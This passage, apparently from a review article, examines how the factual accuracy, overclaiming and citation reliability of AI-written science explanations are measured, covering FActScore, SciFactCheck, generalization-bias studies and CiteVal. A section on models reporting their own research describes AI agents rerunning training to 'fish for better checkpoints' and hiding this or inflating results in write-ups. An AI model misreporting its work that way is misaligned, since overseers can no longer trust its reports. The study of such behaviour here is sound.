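where M, P, S and C are the numbers of checks with each verdict, in that order. An answer that meets 15 checks and misses 5 scores 0.75. One that meets 15 and contradicts 5 scores (15 − 10)/(15 + 10) = 0.20. FActScore and VeriScore do not make this distinction, although an explanation that leaves out the side effects of a drug and one that gets them wrong need different responses from an editor. The disadvantage is that someone has to produce a list of checks for every question.

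### How much depends on the judge

Min and colleagues first had people do all the scoring, at about $4 per biography. They then built an automatic version and reported that its scores came within 2 percentage points of the human ones, but only when the best judge was chosen for each model under test. One judge, based on a small LLaMA model, came within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but underestimated PerplexityAI's score by 9.9 points.

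A judge can also get the total right while misjudging individual claims, because approving ten false claims and rejecting ten true ones cancel out. Min and colleagues saw something like this with a LLaMA-based judge, which made more mistakes on individual claims than ChatGPT, but whose mistakes were more evenly balanced. ChatGPT mostly erred by approving unsupported claims, so its totals were often too high. A judge whose mistakes balance is useful for ranking models, but not much use for showing a reader which sentences to distrust.

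Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt the software to run on openly available models. Their version reproduced the original ranking of ten models, with a correlation above 0.99, but the scores themselves were quite different. The same GPT-4 biographies scored 73 with the original ChatGPT-based judge, 60 with the LLaMA-based judge and 50 with OpenFActScore. Some of the judges they tried were far from the human score. The open model Olmo gave InstructGPT's biographies 67.1, while people gave them 42.5. Small details of the software also affect the score. In the original code, if the judge's answer contains neither "true" nor "false", the claim counts as supported unless the answer includes "not", "cannot", "unknown" or "information".

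Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five leading factuality metrics on 11 datasets covering summaries, retrieval-augmented answers and question answering. The metrics were inconsistent with one another and often gave inaccurate estimates of a system's overall performance. They were also biased against text that paraphrased its source heavily or drew on distant parts of it. This bias is worrying for science communication because a good explanation for lay readers replaces the paper's terms with ordinary words and may combine a result from the middle with a limitation from the end. A model that copies phrases from the literature could outscore one that explains the same findings clearly. Godbole and Jia advise users to check a metric by hand in their own field before relying on it.

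Splitting a text into claims can still improve fact-checking. Vinod and Erk (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking*, measured how much each component of such a system contributes. For each of 300 biomedical statements, the system had to decide whether a paired research abstract supported it. The full system reached an F1 of 66.7%, which fell to 60.3% without splitting and 62.0% without web search. The largest drop, to 52.1%, came from replacing the final judge, a language model that weighed the verdicts on the claims together, with a simple majority vote. So splitting helps, but treating every claim as equally important, as FActScore and VeriScore do, can lose much of the benefit.

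### SciFactCheck

Min and colleagues chose biographies because they suit FActScore, which assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally and that the source does not contradict itself. Two annotators who labelled the same biographies agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the model. Min and colleagues suggest that scientific literature could serve as a source for texts about scientific findings. But they warn that the score is unsuitable for nuanced or debatable facts and for sources that often conflict, and both are common in science.

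Abu Ahmad and colleagues applied the method to science anyway in SciFactCheck, a benchmark of 2,500 concepts, 500 from each of five fields: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. For the first four fields, they searched a large collection of academic papers for survey articles with more than 100 citations. A language model named the main concept of each survey, and they reviewed the results by hand. The search returned too few surveys in the humanities, so they used 500 articles from the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* instead, which means the "arts and humanities" scores cover only philosophy.

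Each of the 18 models wrote a 200-word paragraph about every concept. The task was closed-book, except that two of the systems had their own search component. The prompt asked for a generic paragraph that contained only factual scientific claims and did not name particular studies, authors or research groups. A separate prompt then asked for references. Keeping names and citations out of the paragraph makes the two tasks easier to score separately, but it also removes some of the easiest claims to check, such as who found something and when, and probably encourages vague ones.

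Abu Ahmad and colleagues scored the paragraphs in two ways. Both used VeriScore's extractor, so both started from the same claims.

| | OpenFActScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The survey or encyclopedia article behind the concept | Google results from the past year |
| What the judge reads | The five most relevant paragraphs | Titles and snippets |
| Judge | Gemma 7B | A fine-tuned Llama 3 model |
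| Score | Supported share, with the penalty for short answers | F1 at K = 19 |
| Models scored | 18 | 8, because of cost |

### Why the two scores disagree

Paragraphs that do well on one score are only slightly more likely to do well on the other. Across 15,000 paragraphs, the correlation was the 0.22 mentioned earlier, where 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 that they have no linear relationship. One score therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other (0.22 squared is about 0.05).

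Abu Ahmad and colleagues attribute this mainly to the evidence. For example, in their human study, paragraphs about polypropylene, a common plastic, averaged 0.24 when the survey was the evidence and 0.67 with web search. Many websites describe polypropylene, while a survey article may deal with only one of its uses. Paragraphs about PDOL, a polymer electrolyte in development for batteries, averaged 0.72 with the survey and 0.19 with web search. The survey covers this specialist subject, but a search limited to the past year may return very little about it.

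A survey with over 100 citations is more trustworthy than an arbitrary web page, but it isn't meant to contain every true statement about its subject. Web search covers far more, including poor sources. Most of the evidence came from scientific sites, but Facebook was the most frequent source for the philosophy concepts. The one-year limit excludes superseded findings and also many older papers that first established a fact.

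Still, the evidence probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. The two scores also use different judges, and changing the judge can move a score by many points, as it did with the biographies. VeriScore also rewards longer answers, so two paragraphs with the same supported share can receive different VeriScores. Isolating the effect of the evidence would require running the same judge and formula on both sources, which Abu Ahmad and colleagues did not do. They recommend reporting several scores based on different evidence, which would show readers the disagreement but not which score to believe.

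### What happened when people judged the claims

Abu Ahmad and colleagues also ran a pilot study to compare the scores with human judgement. They took paragraphs by two models, GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's Sonar, on 50 concepts, choosing the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring concepts in each field. The sample therefore over-represents extreme scores. They drew 958 claims from these paragraphs and assigned two annotators to each field. The annotators did not know which model had written each claim. All ten had at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant field, but only two had a doctorate, so "experts" slightly overstates their qualifications.

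The annotators first decided whether each claim was check-worthy, meaning specific and factual enough for evidence to settle it. If it was, they decided whether it was factually correct, using a reference document that contained the survey article and the search snippets VeriScore had retrieved.

| Comparison | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator with annotator: is the claim check-worthy? | 77% | 0.29 |
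| Annotator with annotator: is it factual? | 72% | 0.30 |
| VeriScore with annotators: is it factual? | 69% | 0.27 |
| OpenFActScore with annotators: is it factual? | 61% | 0.05 |

OpenFActScore did barely better than chance. It agreed with the annotators 61% of the time, and its kappa of 0.05 implies that random labels in the same proportions would have agreed about 59% of the time. VeriScore did better, agreeing with the annotators nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

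That comparison favors VeriScore because the annotators used its snippets as their main reference. If a claim about exosomes (tiny particles that cells release) is true but no snippet mentions it, VeriScore will mark it unsupported. An annotator who relies on the same snippets probably will too, because both lack the same evidence. Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A fairer test would have the annotators find their own evidence, but that would take much longer.

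The result is also hard to interpret because agreement among the annotators was low. If two people with degrees in a field often disagree about a claim, a checker cannot match both of them. VeriScore's 0.27 may therefore reflect the difficulty of the task as much as the quality of the tool. Agreement also varied greatly by field. For factuality, it was highest in the life sciences and lowest in the humanities. Song and colleagues recruited annotators for a similar task, comparing claims from general texts with search results, and those annotators reached a kappa of 0.73. The gap is large, although the numbers are not strictly comparable because they come from different versions of the measure.

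Some annotators seem to have applied different rules. For video diffusion models (systems that generate video), both annotators considered all 20 claims check-worthy but agreed on whether a claim was factual in only 3 cases (15%). Two people guessing at random would usually agree more often. Most likely, one annotator accepted most of the claims and the other rejected most, perhaps because one wanted explicit confirmation in the reference document and the other accepted a plausible match. Clearer instructions might fix such disagreements.

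### When is a claim worth checking?

The factuality figures cover only the 654 of 958 claims that both annotators thought were worth checking. At least one annotator rejected each of the other 304, but the raw agreement rate implies that both rejected only about 85 of them, so the annotators disagreed about most of the excluded claims.

The clear cases look as one would expect. Both annotators accepted "Micropores are less than 2 nanometers in size" and "Exosomes can carry genetic material". Both rejected "Staff in hospitals are motivated to strive for excellence in patient care" as too vague. From the claims that divided them, Abu Ahmad and colleagues identify three recurring sources of disagreement:

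- **Scope.** Some claims hold under particular conditions but leave the conditions out. One is that exosomes enhance cell proliferation in regenerative medicine. This is true in some settings, and an annotator must decide whether to supply the missing conditions or reject the claim for lacking them. The earlier example of "superior" silver coatings belongs here too.
- **Interpretation of terms.** "Climate-induced migration can create fertile ground for conflict" divided the annotators in social science. One took "conflict" to mean social tension of any kind and considered the claim checkable. The other found it too vague.
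- **The boundary of science.** "Cynosarges contributed to the athletic landscape of ancient Athens" concerns a public gymnasium. One annotator treated the statement as a historical fact that sources could confirm. The other doubted that it was a scientific claim at all.

These examples come from a first look at the data, and the authors say a deeper analysis might find more. The boundary problem looks the easiest to solve. For most readers it doesn't matter whether a statement about an Athenian gymnasium is "scientific", as long as someone can check it, so a benchmark could drop the requirement that statements be scientific. The scope problem is much harder, because leaving out conditions is one of the main ways science explanations mislead.

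The standard also seems to have differed between fields. Both computing annotators rejected a claim that a type of image model gives "more accurate" representations, because it did not say more accurate than what. The claim about "superior" silver coatings has the same defect, but the engineering annotators were split on it. Two annotators per field are too few to show whether the difference is between the fields or only between these four people.

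Some problems arise during claim extraction, before anyone judges the claims. Both annotators rejected "These initiatives analyze decent work", presumably because it does not say which initiatives. The original paragraph may have named them. VeriScore's extractor is meant to fill in such references but evidently failed to do so here, so the annotators judged the claim without the context that a reader of the paragraph would have had.

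OpenFActScore and VeriScore have no equivalent of the annotators' first question, so every claim the extractor produces goes to the judge, including vague ones. A web search for the claim about hospital staff would probably find a hospital website that supports it, and the model would get credit for a sentence that tells the reader nothing. A precise claim, such as the size of a micropore, can fail because of one wrong digit. Models may therefore be able to raise their scores by being vaguer, although Abu Ahmad and colleagues did not test this.

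The problem extends beyond SciFactCheck. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) points out that researchers have not used a common setup with a reliable metric to evaluate methods for making models more factual. If the metric rewards vagueness or copied phrasing, a training method that optimizes for it could raise scores while making explanations worse.

### How to read a score of 0.65

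The 18 models in SciFactCheck averaged between 0.58 and 0.67 on OpenFActScore, so 0.65 is a typical result. It means that the judge found support in a single survey or encyclopedia article for roughly 65% of the claims that the extractor took from an average paragraph. (The penalty for short answers makes little difference, because the paragraphs usually contain well over 10 claims.)

If an explanation scores 0.65, the 35% of claims without support are not necessarily false. When Song and colleagues checked 144 unsupported claims, search results contradicted only 9. The true error rate is probably higher than that, because a search will rarely find a page that contradicts an invented statistic. A score of 0.65 could therefore reflect a few false claims and many true ones that the survey does not cover, or it could reflect many more false claims.

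A VeriScore of about 0.65 is even harder to interpret, because it mixes accuracy with length. With K = 19, all of these paragraphs would get roughly that score:

| Claims | Supported | Supported share | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 100% | 0.64 |
| 21 | 13 | 62% | 0.65 |
| 39 | 19 | 49% | 0.66 |

Anyone who publishes a VeriScore should therefore also report the precision and the number of claims. Min and colleagues similarly suggest reporting FActScore with the average number of claims and the share of questions that the model declined to answer.

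An average score is also a poor guide to any single paragraph. For most models, the standard deviation of OpenFActScores across concepts was 0.20 to 0.24, so a model that averages 0.65 will quite often produce paragraphs that score below 0.45 or above 0.85. Readers can't use the verdicts on individual claims to find the errors either, because OpenFActScore agreed so little with the annotators.

The score is more useful for comparing models on the same concepts with the same evidence and judge, because many of the mistakes will then affect all the models alike. This works best when the models' scores are far apart. The near-perfect correlation that Lage and Ostermann found came from ten models whose original scores ran from 17 to 73, whereas the models in SciFactCheck are within 9 points of one another. With 2,500 paragraphs per model, the random error in each average is only about half a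 point, so a gap of 2 points is probably not due to chance. But the judge could still cause such a gap by scoring one model's phrasing higher than another's.

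## How often do models overstate scientific findings?

A summary can overstate a study by leaving out the conditions under which a result held or by turning a cautious conclusion into advice, even if a claim-by-claim checker finds support for every sentence. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three changes of this kind. The table paraphrases examples from their data.

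| Change | Original | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped qualifier | At weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg, dulaglutide improved blood-sugar control more than a placebo did over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. | Dulaglutide is a safe and effective way to improve blood-sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes. |
| Past tense to present | Drinking caffeinated coffee did not lead to significantly more early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. | Drinking caffeinated coffee does not significantly increase early heartbeats. |
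| Description to advice | The results support using the Mediterranean diet to prevent further illness in heart patients. | Heart patients should consider the Mediterranean diet. |

The dulaglutide summary is a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category without a quantifier such as "many" or "75%". Generics are ambiguous. For example, "children like sweets" could refer to some, most or all children. The past tense limits a result to the people who took part in the study, while the present tense suggests that it holds for others too. Advice is an even stronger claim, and researchers may have avoided giving it because their evidence was too weak.

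Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether a summary went beyond the original, not whether the broader claim was justified. That is a reasonable standard for someone who asked for a summary of a particular text. But the broader claim may still be true, so their results measure how often summaries are unfaithful to the original rather than how often they are false.

### 4,900 summaries by ten models

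Peters and Chin-Yee collected 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, 100 from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and 100 full-length medical articles. Ten models, six of them tested in March 2025, wrote 4,900 summaries. The coders labelled a text "generalized" if its results included at least one generic, present-tense or action-guiding claim, and "restricted" otherwise. A third coder, who did not know who or what had written the texts, agreed closely with them (kappas between 0.79 and 0.95). Agreement on factuality in SciFactCheck was much lower, with a kappa of 0.30, probably because grammar is easier to judge than evidence.

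Of the original abstracts, 20 of the 100 medical ones and 88 of the 100 others already generalized, a total of 108 (54%). The medical abstracts are the better test because a model can hardly broaden an abstract that already generalizes. The table shows how many of the 100 medical summaries generalized when the prompt only asked for a summary, and when it also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

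| | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original medical abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |

The study's best-known result, that the worst models overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, comes from subtracting the 20 abstracts from these counts. DeepSeek with the simple prompt gives 46 − 20 = 26, and LLaMA 3.3 with the accuracy prompt gives 93 − 20 = 73. The Claude models had the lowest rates, and Peters and Chin-Yee report that none of them differed significantly from the abstracts. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count of 40 summaries was only one below the 41 for ChatGPT-4.5, which they report as significantly different.

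Their breakdown for the older models suggests that the "generalized" label mostly tracks tense. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries that generalized when the abstract had not equaled the number that changed from past to present tense. For GPT-4 Turbo with the simple prompt, both were 41 out of 200. The same model turned a non-generic claim into a generic one in 51 summaries, so at least ten of those changes did not affect the label, presumably because the abstract already contained another present-tense claim. The label would also miss "dulaglutide was safe and effective", which is in the past tense but leaves out the dose and the 26 weeks.

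Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at a temperature of 0 the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Asking for accuracy raised the odds by a factor of 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. Summary length could also explain the increase, because one generalized claim is enough to label a whole summary as generalized and longer summaries have more chances to contain one. The analysis did not control for length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, generalized less often when asked for accuracy.

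### Do people exaggerate less?

In *NEJM Journal Watch*, experts summarize medical research for other experts. Peters and Chin-Yee compared its summaries of the 100 full-length articles in their sample with summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The experts' summaries did not generalize significantly more than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

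The 4.85 figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, although the study's abstract describes it as "nearly five times more likely". Odds are the number of cases that have a feature divided by the number that do not. If 30 of 100 expert summaries generalized, their odds would be 30/70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 2.08, which corresponds to about 68 summaries in 100, a little over twice as many. The figure also combines models with very different results. The regression coefficients imply an odds ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through its programming interface and about 29 for DeepSeek.

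*Journal Watch* authors are also an unusually careful comparison group. Peters and Chin-Yee did not test press offices, which have stronger reasons to exaggerate because they compete for attention and funding. They cite earlier studies in which scientists and science reporters often overgeneralized or exaggerated findings. They found that three models did worse than specialist summarizers, but this does not show whether a chatbot exaggerates more than a press release or a newspaper article about the same study.

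Some of the exaggeration comes from scientists themselves, and a faithful summary of an exaggerated abstract would repeat it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, cite analyses showing that many scientists use generics even for results from small, unrepresentative samples. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, compared 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers with the evidence later in the same papers. They conclude that such claims are rarely false outright but often go beyond the evidence, because of how they are phrased and because they omit important details.

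Readers may broaden the claim further. Peters and colleagues asked 432 people to rate how widely conclusions from psychology and medicine applied, on a scale from 1 ("only to the people studied") to 5 ("all people"). For generics, psychologists' ratings were 0.32 points lower than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' were 0.48 points lower. A patient may therefore read "statins reduce cardiovascular events" more broadly than the scientist who wrote it intended.

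### Tests on newer models

Most of the models in the 2025 study are now obsolete. Peters and colleagues put the same questions about generics to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each. Both models rated the generics as applying more widely than laypeople did, by 0.25 and 0.53 points, and as more credible, by 1.05 and 0.69 points. When asked to choose the best wording for a statistically significant result of medium size, ChatGPT-5 picked the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", in 52% of its answers, compared with 6% of people. DeepSeek mostly chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", as most people did. The wording a model selects from a list may differ from what it writes in a summary.

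Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested what current systems write. Seven systems searched for sources and wrote reports with citations. The researchers then scored the reports in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the main conclusions from the report, keeping any qualifications.
2. One agent searches all the documents that the report cites for evidence in favour of each conclusion. Another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it.
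3. The program groups the evidence by topic, so that findings about speed, for example, are compared with other findings about speed.
4. A judge model scores the conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

The researchers count a score of 3 or more as a material overstatement and 4 or more as a severe one. The table gives the results for the largest of their four question sets.

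| System | Materially overstated | Severely overstated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

Some conclusions left out the conditions of an experiment, and others combined separate results into a claim that no source had tested. In one report, a system recommended three ways of making a model faster and concluded that together they would keep a very large model fast. Each had worked in some settings, but none of the evidence covered all three together. Systems also overstated more when the question asked which of two approaches "appears more promising", perhaps because a system that has to choose leaves out the case for the other approach.

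The Claude models did worse than the GPT models here, the reverse of the 2025 result. The two tests differ too much to show that the models' relative performance changed. Peters and Chin-Yee gave models a text and examined the grammar of their summaries. Singha Roy and colleagues compared conclusions with the full cited documents, including pages the system had never opened. Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the documents it cited, and Luna opened 19%. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which will often omit limitations discussed near the end of a paper.

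The percentages are uncertain because a model did the judging. When two people scored 73 conclusions, they gave the same score 58% of the time, and the judge matched one of them 56% of the time. But when the judge labeled a conclusion a material overstatement, that person agreed only 62% of the time. The true rates may be lower than those in the table, although the judge could also have missed some cases. Judging errors probably don't explain the gap between Gemini and the GPT models, because the gap is so large.

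In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 178 requests that people had sent to a commercial science agent, such as checking whether an effect in three attached papers replicates. Three judge models assessed each result. Overclaiming was the most common failure, appearing in 31.4% of the 4,806 assessments. All nine models scored lower on scientific accuracy than on communication, averaging 6.22 and 7.33 out of 10. The company behind the agent ran the study, there was no human baseline, and the judges disagreed about which model was best. The 31.4% is a share of assessments of whole tasks, so it can't be compared with the percentages of conclusions above.

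### When models report on their own research

Seeing only part of the evidence might explain why a model overstates someone else's paper, but not why it would overstate experiments it ran itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for training speed, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

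Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score, and their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the reruns in its transcript as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both models described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or came from earlier work. Owen and Bye note that these descriptions were not directly untrue. A checker that looked up each statement separately could have passed them.

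*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) traces a similar problem to the files that agents read. The agents evaluated their experiments using reports from earlier stages rather than the raw logs. In later text, they then repeated the positive indicators and ignored basic failures. When writing papers, Claude Code called its work "the first ever paper" in a field or claimed "seminal contributions", whatever the results.

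Agents do not always overstate their findings. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents started with more marketable claims and replaced them with negative results. Subordinate agents misrepresented results in five cases, but the agent in charge, which had explicit instructions to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft. Two case studies cannot show how often such checks succeed, but they do show that inflated write-ups are avoidable.

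### Wording certainty and token probabilities

Comparing claims with evidence is slow, so researchers have looked for signs of overclaiming in the text itself. Abu Ahmad and colleagues used two such signs in SciFactCheck. The first is the certainty of the wording, which a program scores from 1 to 6 for each sentence and then averages. "This may reduce inflammation" should score lower than "this reduces inflammation".

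The second is how probable the model's own tokens were. If a paragraph has n tokens and the model gave the i-th one a probability of pᵢ, the score is

(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

A score of 0 means the model gave every token it wrote a probability of 100%. A score of −0.125 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 88%, and −0.154 to about 86%.

Those two numbers are the medians for general models and for scientifically fine-tuned ones. For wording certainty, scored from 1 to 6, the medians were 4.837 and 4.869. Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models are "internally less confident yet linguistically more assertive". Both differences are statistically significant, but with thousands of paragraphs in each group, even tiny differences will be. A reader would be unlikely to notice a 0.03-point difference in wording certainty.

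The conclusion also does not hold for most individual models. The table compares each fine-tuned model with the general model its developers started from. The token probabilities are converted from the published medians.

| General model → fine-tuned model | Wording certainty | Typical token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B → OpenScholar-8B | 4.821 → 4.820 | 70% → 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → SciLitLLM1.5-7B | 4.845 → 4.806 | 89% → 85% |
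| Qwen3-8B → S1-Base-8B | 4.892 → 4.940 | 91% → 87% |
| Tulu-2-7B → SciTulu-7B | 4.812 → 4.854 | 85% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B → SciLitLLM1.5-14B | 4.860 → 4.845 | 89% → 91% |
| Qwen3-32B → S1-Base-32B | 4.877 → 4.898 | 86% → 90% |
| Tulu-2-70B → SciTulu-70B | 4.826 → 4.839 | 82% → 85% |

Wording became more assertive in four pairs and less assertive in two, with no significant change in OpenScholar. Token probabilities rose in the three pairs with the largest models and fell in the other four, so the effect of fine-tuning may depend on model size, though seven pairs are too few to be sure. Only S1-Base-8B and SciTulu-7B fit both halves of the conclusion. The group comparison probably looked clearer because the general group included two Llama 2 chat models that had some of the highest token probabilities, though none of the scientific models was fine-tuned directly from either.

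Neither measure detects overclaims directly. A low token probability may only mean that several words with the same meaning, such as "shows" and "demonstrates", would have fitted equally well. Confident wording is also appropriate for well-established facts. A correct, confident explanation of why metals conduct electricity would score higher for certainty than a hedged paragraph that exaggerates a preliminary trial. Measuring certainty would also miss the kind of overstatement that James and colleagues attribute to missing details. Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure has been validated as a test of overclaiming.

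All 18 models averaged between 4.7 and 5.0 for wording certainty, but the prompt makes these scores even harder to interpret. It limited answers to factual scientific claims and ruled out naming studies, so a model that followed it had little reason to write "one small trial suggests".

The instructions may also explain why the models' wording was almost equally certain across fields. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to rate how strongly human authors state their claims in journal articles, and found the strongest claims in the formal sciences and the weakest in the humanities and social sciences. Models that write as confidently about philosophy as about engineering may be overstating the philosophy findings, but testing this would require a prompt that allows hedging.

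### How to reduce overclaiming

The most promising results come from letting a model read the full sources and telling it how to use them. Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 answer 61 questions again. In some runs, the models received the complete documents their first reports had cited, and in some, the prompt also told them to match their claims to the strength of the evidence. The table gives the share of conclusions that were materially overstated.

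| | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

The combination cut overstatement by more than half in both models. The reports became 30% to 40% longer, and the number of conclusions fell only slightly, so drawing fewer conclusions does not fully explain the improvement. In one example, Sonnet 5 or Luna first advised that protection of a model's older knowledge should be "soft and probabilistic", although the evidence also supported permanent protection. The revised version listed both options.

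These results also suggest that asking for care does not always make summaries worse, even though an accuracy prompt backfired in 2025. That prompt, "Do not introduce any inaccuracies", does not specify how to change a sentence, whereas an instruction about the strength of evidence does. The models are also newer than the ones given that prompt.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of 0 for high-stakes summaries, which developers can set but people using a chat window often cannot. They also suggest that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. Using the past tense need not make a summary less convincing. In the survey by Peters and colleagues, participants rated past-tense conclusions as slightly more credible than generics, by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Hedged versions with "might" or "the study suggests" scored 0.14 points lower, although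 64% of participants chose "this study suggests" when asked for the best wording. Several thought "might" was too vague to be informative.

Changing the tense alone is a weak remedy, because it would improve a model's score on the 2025 test without restoring a missing dose, time limit or comparison group. Instructing the model to include those details would address the problem more directly.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models rated the strength of evidence in research on microbes and cancer much as experts did. GPT-5 was slightly stricter than the experts, and the Gemini 2.5 models were slightly more lenient. This suggests that some overclaiming arises when a model writes the summary, even if it can assess the study reasonably well. A developer could test this by asking the model to rate the evidence before writing,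 then checking whether the summary's wording becomes more cautious when the rating is low.

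## How many of the sources that models cite do not exist or do not support the claim?

Checking a citation means asking three separate questions: does the work exist, is it relevant, and does it support the claim? Suppose a chatbot writes that vitamin D tablets halve the risk of influenza in older adults, and cites a paper. The paper may not exist, it may be about dairy cattle, or it may report a trial of vitamin D against influenza in older adults that found no benefit.

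Each question takes more work than the one before. A program can check whether a work exists by looking up its title in a database. Judging relevance usually requires at least the abstract. To judge support, someone has to find the right passage and compare it with the sentence, and often they can't open the paper. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) describes a test of research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a report with citations. Of the real papers these agents cited, 37% were closed or behind a paywall. This is probably one reason the largest studies of citations only check whether the work exists.

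### Looking up references with CiteVal

CiteVal is the citation score that Abu Ahmad and colleagues built for SciFactCheck. To compute it, they looked up each of a model's references in Crossref, a database where publishers register their works:

1. A program splits the reference into its parts, such as authors, year and title.
2. If there is a DOI, the program looks it up and compares the registered title with the one in the reference.
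3. The program also searches Crossref for the title and takes the best match among the first ten results.
4. The reference counts as real if either lookup finds a title at least 90% similar to the cited one.

The check does not compare authors, year or journal, because a model's version of these often differs from Crossref's for harmless reasons, such as an abbreviated journal name. A reference with a real title and invented authors would therefore pass.

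CiteVal is the F1 score of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R). If a model gives n references and v of them are real, P is v/n and R is v/M, capped at 1, where M is the target of 5 citations mentioned at the outset. A model that gives 8 references, 3 of them real, has a precision of 3/8 = 0.375 and a recall of 3/5 = 0.6, so its score is 2 × 0.375 × 0.6 / (0.375 + 0.6) = 0.46. Without the five invented references, it would have scored 0.75. The highest average among the 18 models was 0.45, about what a model gets for giving four references, two of them real. The lowest was 0.01, from a model that often repeated the two sample references in the prompt. The researchers discarded those repeats.

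Abu Ahmad and colleagues validated the score on 115 references that two models had given for ten concepts. One annotator looked up each reference by hand. The researchers tried three thresholds for title similarity. The error counts in the last row follow from the accuracy and recall they report.

| Similarity required | Invented references accepted | Real references rejected | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
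| 80% | 24 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 8 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 95% | 5 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Models invent titles that sound like real ones, so a lenient threshold accepts many of them, while a strict one rejects real works when the model drops a subtitle. The 90% threshold is a sensible compromise, but 8 of the 39 references it accepted did not exist, so CiteVal scores probably make models look somewhat more reliable than they are. The researchers also chose the threshold on the same 115 references they used to measure accuracy, which tends to overstate a method's accuracy.

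The DOI lookup made little difference because only 6 of the 115 references included a DOI. Five of those DOIs did not exist, and the sixth belonged to a different paper.

The annotator also judged 25 of the 35 existing references to be on topic (the accuracy figures imply that only 34 existed). All 10 off-topic references were in the arts and humanities, where CiteVal scores were also highest. Those scores may be high because short philosophical titles are easy to get right by accident. However, the sample included only two arts and humanities concepts, so the 10 references could come from one or two bad lists. *BizSage* (2026) also reports off-topic citations in an audit of literature surveys by several research agents. One agent, InternAgent-1.5, invented only five references, but roughly 40% of its real ones came from unrelated fields.

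CiteVal does not test whether cited sources support the claims, as Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. One obstacle they mention is the number of papers without public full text. The design of the test is another, because the model lists its references after a whole paragraph and does not link them to particular sentences.

### Two audits of published papers

CiteVal measures what models produce when asked for references. Two audits from May 2026 examined the references that end up in scientific papers, after authors, reviewers and editors have had a chance to remove mistakes.

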